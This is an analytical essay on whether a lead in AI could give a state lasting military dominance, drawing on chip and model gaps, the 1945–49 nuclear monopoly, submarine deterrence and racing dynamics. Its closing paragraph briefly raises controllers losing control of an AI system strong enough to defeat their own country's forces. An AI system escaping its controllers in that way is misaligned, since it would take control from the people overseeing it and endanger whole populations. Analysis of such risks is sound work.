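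AI has already advanced some fields by decades, but not others. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) calculates that, at the 1994 to 2016 rate of progress, scientists would not have predicted protein shapes as accurately as the AlphaFold program soon did until the 2070s. One AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations, a gain that better computers alone would not have delivered until about 2045. Both tasks suit a computer, and researchers can check the answers against large bodies of existing data, whereas they still have to fly a missile to know that it works.

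Armed forces may be slower than factories to absorb AI. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, for OpenAI's *AI and International Security*. He compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast with a wired jaw. The US Air Force's twenty-year neglect of laser-guided bombs supports his point. The Pentagon now wants to put new commercial models into use within thirty days of their release, but reorganising a division around a model takes longer than installing it.

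The best reply is that some weapons are pure software. An AI that finds flaws in computer systems needs no factory, and its owners can run as many copies as their chips allow. A large lead in AI research could become a large lead in cyberattack almost at once. AI could also design the robots and run the factories that make everything else, but people would still have to build the first of those factories at the ordinary speed.

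### How far China trails

Estimates of the American lead vary with what people measure. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the US Army's cyber institute, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, put openly available models about three months behind the best ones. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated a four-month lag for China's open models. Bloomberg Intelligence compares performance instead. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that, by this measure, the gap averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then fell to 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent.

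A percentage difference in test scores can't be converted into months of lead, and a small difference in scores can hide a larger difference in difficult work. The comparisons also cover only AI models that companies have released, but Kokotajlo's model concerns what a leader hides.

The reason the gap narrowed matters as much as its size. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on American models, while analysts also credit Chinese firms with using their computers more efficiently. If training on American models explains most of the narrowing, an American company that stopped releasing its best models would widen the gap. Secrecy would achieve less if the main cause was efficiency.

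The American advantage in computing power is much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has as much computing power as about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick. In November Epoch AI estimated that this was about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger's computers draw 170 megawatts and those at Colossus 2 about 946, so Horinger gets about two-fifths as much computing power from each megawatt.

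The gap is even wider in chip production. Advanced AI chips need a special fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's usable supply is 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and will be 11 times as large in 2028. Nvidia's chips also do more with each unit of memory, and that advantage will grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period. Together, these make the total gap about 200 to one in 2026 and about 100 to one in 2028. The gap depends partly on policy. The White House agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

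Chinese companies have so far stayed within a few months of the leaders despite this gap, which suggests that good ideas can make up for a shortage of chips. Dotterrer attributes this to how freely ideas spread. The physics of the atomic bomb has been public for decades, but only nine states have nuclear weapons, because governments can control uranium. By contrast, AI researchers publish their methods, and chips are commercial goods that cross borders easily. He adds that China can generate more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

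But the past few years may be a poor guide if AI takes over research. The number of chips would limit the size of an AI research workforce, whereas human researchers can be as clever with few computers as with many. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz expected commercial AI to spread quickly and leave little advantage to whoever was first, unless computing power became so expensive that only the richest countries and companies could pay for it. The models have spread as he expected, but the cost of building the best ones has also risen steeply.

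### Why four years of nuclear monopoly did not bring dominance

Nuclear weapons are the biggest difference between the present and every earlier case in which a faster power overran its rivals. They are also the closest thing to a test of the argument, because only the United States had them from 1945 to 1949. It did not rule the world in those years. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June.

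One reason is that a country can invent a weapon well before it has built enough to win a war. In the middle of 1948 the United States had about fifty atomic bombs, none of them assembled, and about thirty bombers that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon reported that the planned attack on seventy Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

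The other reason was that the United States did not want to start a war to keep its monopoly. A state with a decisive advantage in AI might hesitate in the same way, although an attack expected to cause few deaths would be easier to order than the one Harmon studied.

Since then several states have acquired a second-strike capability, which makes a monopoly much harder to establish. Missile submarines provide most of it because they are so hard to find. If a rival keeps five at sea and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, the chance of sinking all five is 59 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of sinking them all, the attacker needs a 99.8 per cent chance against each. A single survivor could destroy dozens of cities. The attacker would also have to destroy the rival's land-based missiles and aircraft at the same moment, with a system that nobody had used in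 war.

The calculation treats the five hunts as independent, but a breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine at once. Pruet and colleagues give an example in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 the field has made a century of progress. The United States plans to build twelve new Columbia-class submarines. Before the last of them was first deployed, detection would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of the class's planned life. Generous and colleagues point out that the weapons themselves change slowly. Work on the first of those submarines began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead take about ten years.

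This is the strongest case that AI could undo nuclear deterrence, but it is a thought experiment. Pruet and colleagues mention research on superconductors that might sense a submarine's metal hull more easily, but say that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. The sea might also limit detection in ways that no research could overcome. Faster research would help defenders too, by suggesting quieter hulls, better decoys or other places to hide a weapon. Generous and colleagues think that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, though they warn that the attempt might start an arms race. A defender needs only one working way to retaliate, and it could deliver a bomb by ship or lorry as well as by missile.

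Dominance below the nuclear threshold is easier to imagine. A threat to destroy a city is believable as a response to an invasion, but much less so as a response to a cyberattack or a trade demand. A state far ahead in AI might win many such lesser contests without giving its rivals a reason to use nuclear weapons. That would be a large advantage but not world domination, as the survival of nuclear-armed North Korea suggests.

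### Why racing invites attack

The belief that AI will be decisive could cause a war. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it both raised military power extremely fast and defeated nuclear deterrents. If the rise were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or recognise the threat and stop it. But a state that expected a rival's power to rise suddenly would have reason to attack first. It might use sabotage, cyberattack or a limited strike on the rival's data centres, accepting the risk of retaliation because it believed waiting would mean permanent defeat.

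Secrecy does not solve the problem, because rivals who cannot steal the leader's work may turn to force. If they can steal it, they will keep up and the race will have gained little. The paper finds three circumstances in which a country could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. The country might hide its progress, which is hard for a project that needs so much electricity and so many chips and people. Or its rivals might believe that they could still win. The present gap of a few months fits the third. It makes an attack less tempting but leaves neither side time to check that its systems are safe.

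The paper compares the choice to a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does but would race if the other raced. In its example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone scores 2 and the one left behind scores 0. With those numbers, holding back is the better choice for a government that thinks the other is more than one-in-nine likely to hold back too. The numbers are only illustrative, and if racing alone scored 9 instead of 2, that likelihood would have to be more than one in two.

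Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of sabotage already deters a bid for an AI monopoly, as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear war. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and they want states to strengthen it by agreeing on warning signs and placing data centres far from cities. The threat may be hard to believe, judging by the case of China's nuclear programme. The United States seriously considered crippling the programme in the early 1960s but did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Pruet and colleagues also doubt that a rival would always know when to strike, since a data centre could produce a military breakthrough without any outward sign.

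### Where AI fits the conditions for lasting dominance

The condition that most helped earlier leads last was that rivals could not make or supply the innovation. The ideas behind AI clearly do not meet this condition. Chips come closer, since China lacks the machines to make the best ones, much as it once lacked the grass to feed enough horses. But China can build chip factories, whereas grassland is fixed in place. For now, foreign sellers can also supply what China lacks, as European dealers supplied Ethiopia with rifles. Those who think an AI lead would be decisive reply that it needs to last only until the leader's systems improve themselves faster than anyone can build a factory.

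AI also seems likely to meet countermeasures, and nuclear weapons are already one. Those who think a lead would be decisive would reply that the leader could answer each countermeasure before its rivals could invent the next. That is plausible when both sides are working in software, but less so when the defender has already deployed the countermeasure, as Russia and China have with their nuclear missiles.

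The leader's economy could probably support its lead. American technology companies spend more on AI than most governments spend on their armed forces, and AI that did much of the country's work would make it richer still. China's best counter to an American lead is its industry, because if the decisive weapons turn out to be drones and robots, the country with more factories and electricity may gain more from the same AI than the country that invented it.

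The greatest danger of a bid for dominance is that it would unite other states against the leader. Napoleon's demands had that effect, and an AI monopoly would threaten everyone permanently. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal is meant to avoid this, and Levy and Thompson's finding that states seldom allied against sea powers gives it some support. Other governments might see a leader that sold access to its AI and left them alone as more like Victorian Britain than France in 1810. But Aschenbrenner's plan also requires them to give up any chance of catching up, which Britain never asked of France or Germany.

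AI might matter most by making a state's advantage hard to undo. Mongol power broke up when the khan's heirs quarrelled, and the American army could not tell insurgents from villagers. An AI system would not die and leave rival heirs, and a government that could watch everyone might never face an uprising. Hendrycks and colleagues fear an "unshakable totalitarian regime" of this kind.

Such power would also endanger the state that held it. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that whoever controlled the system, perhaps a single company or a few officials, would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies. And if they lost control of a system strong enough to defeat every other armed force, it could defeat their own country's forces too.
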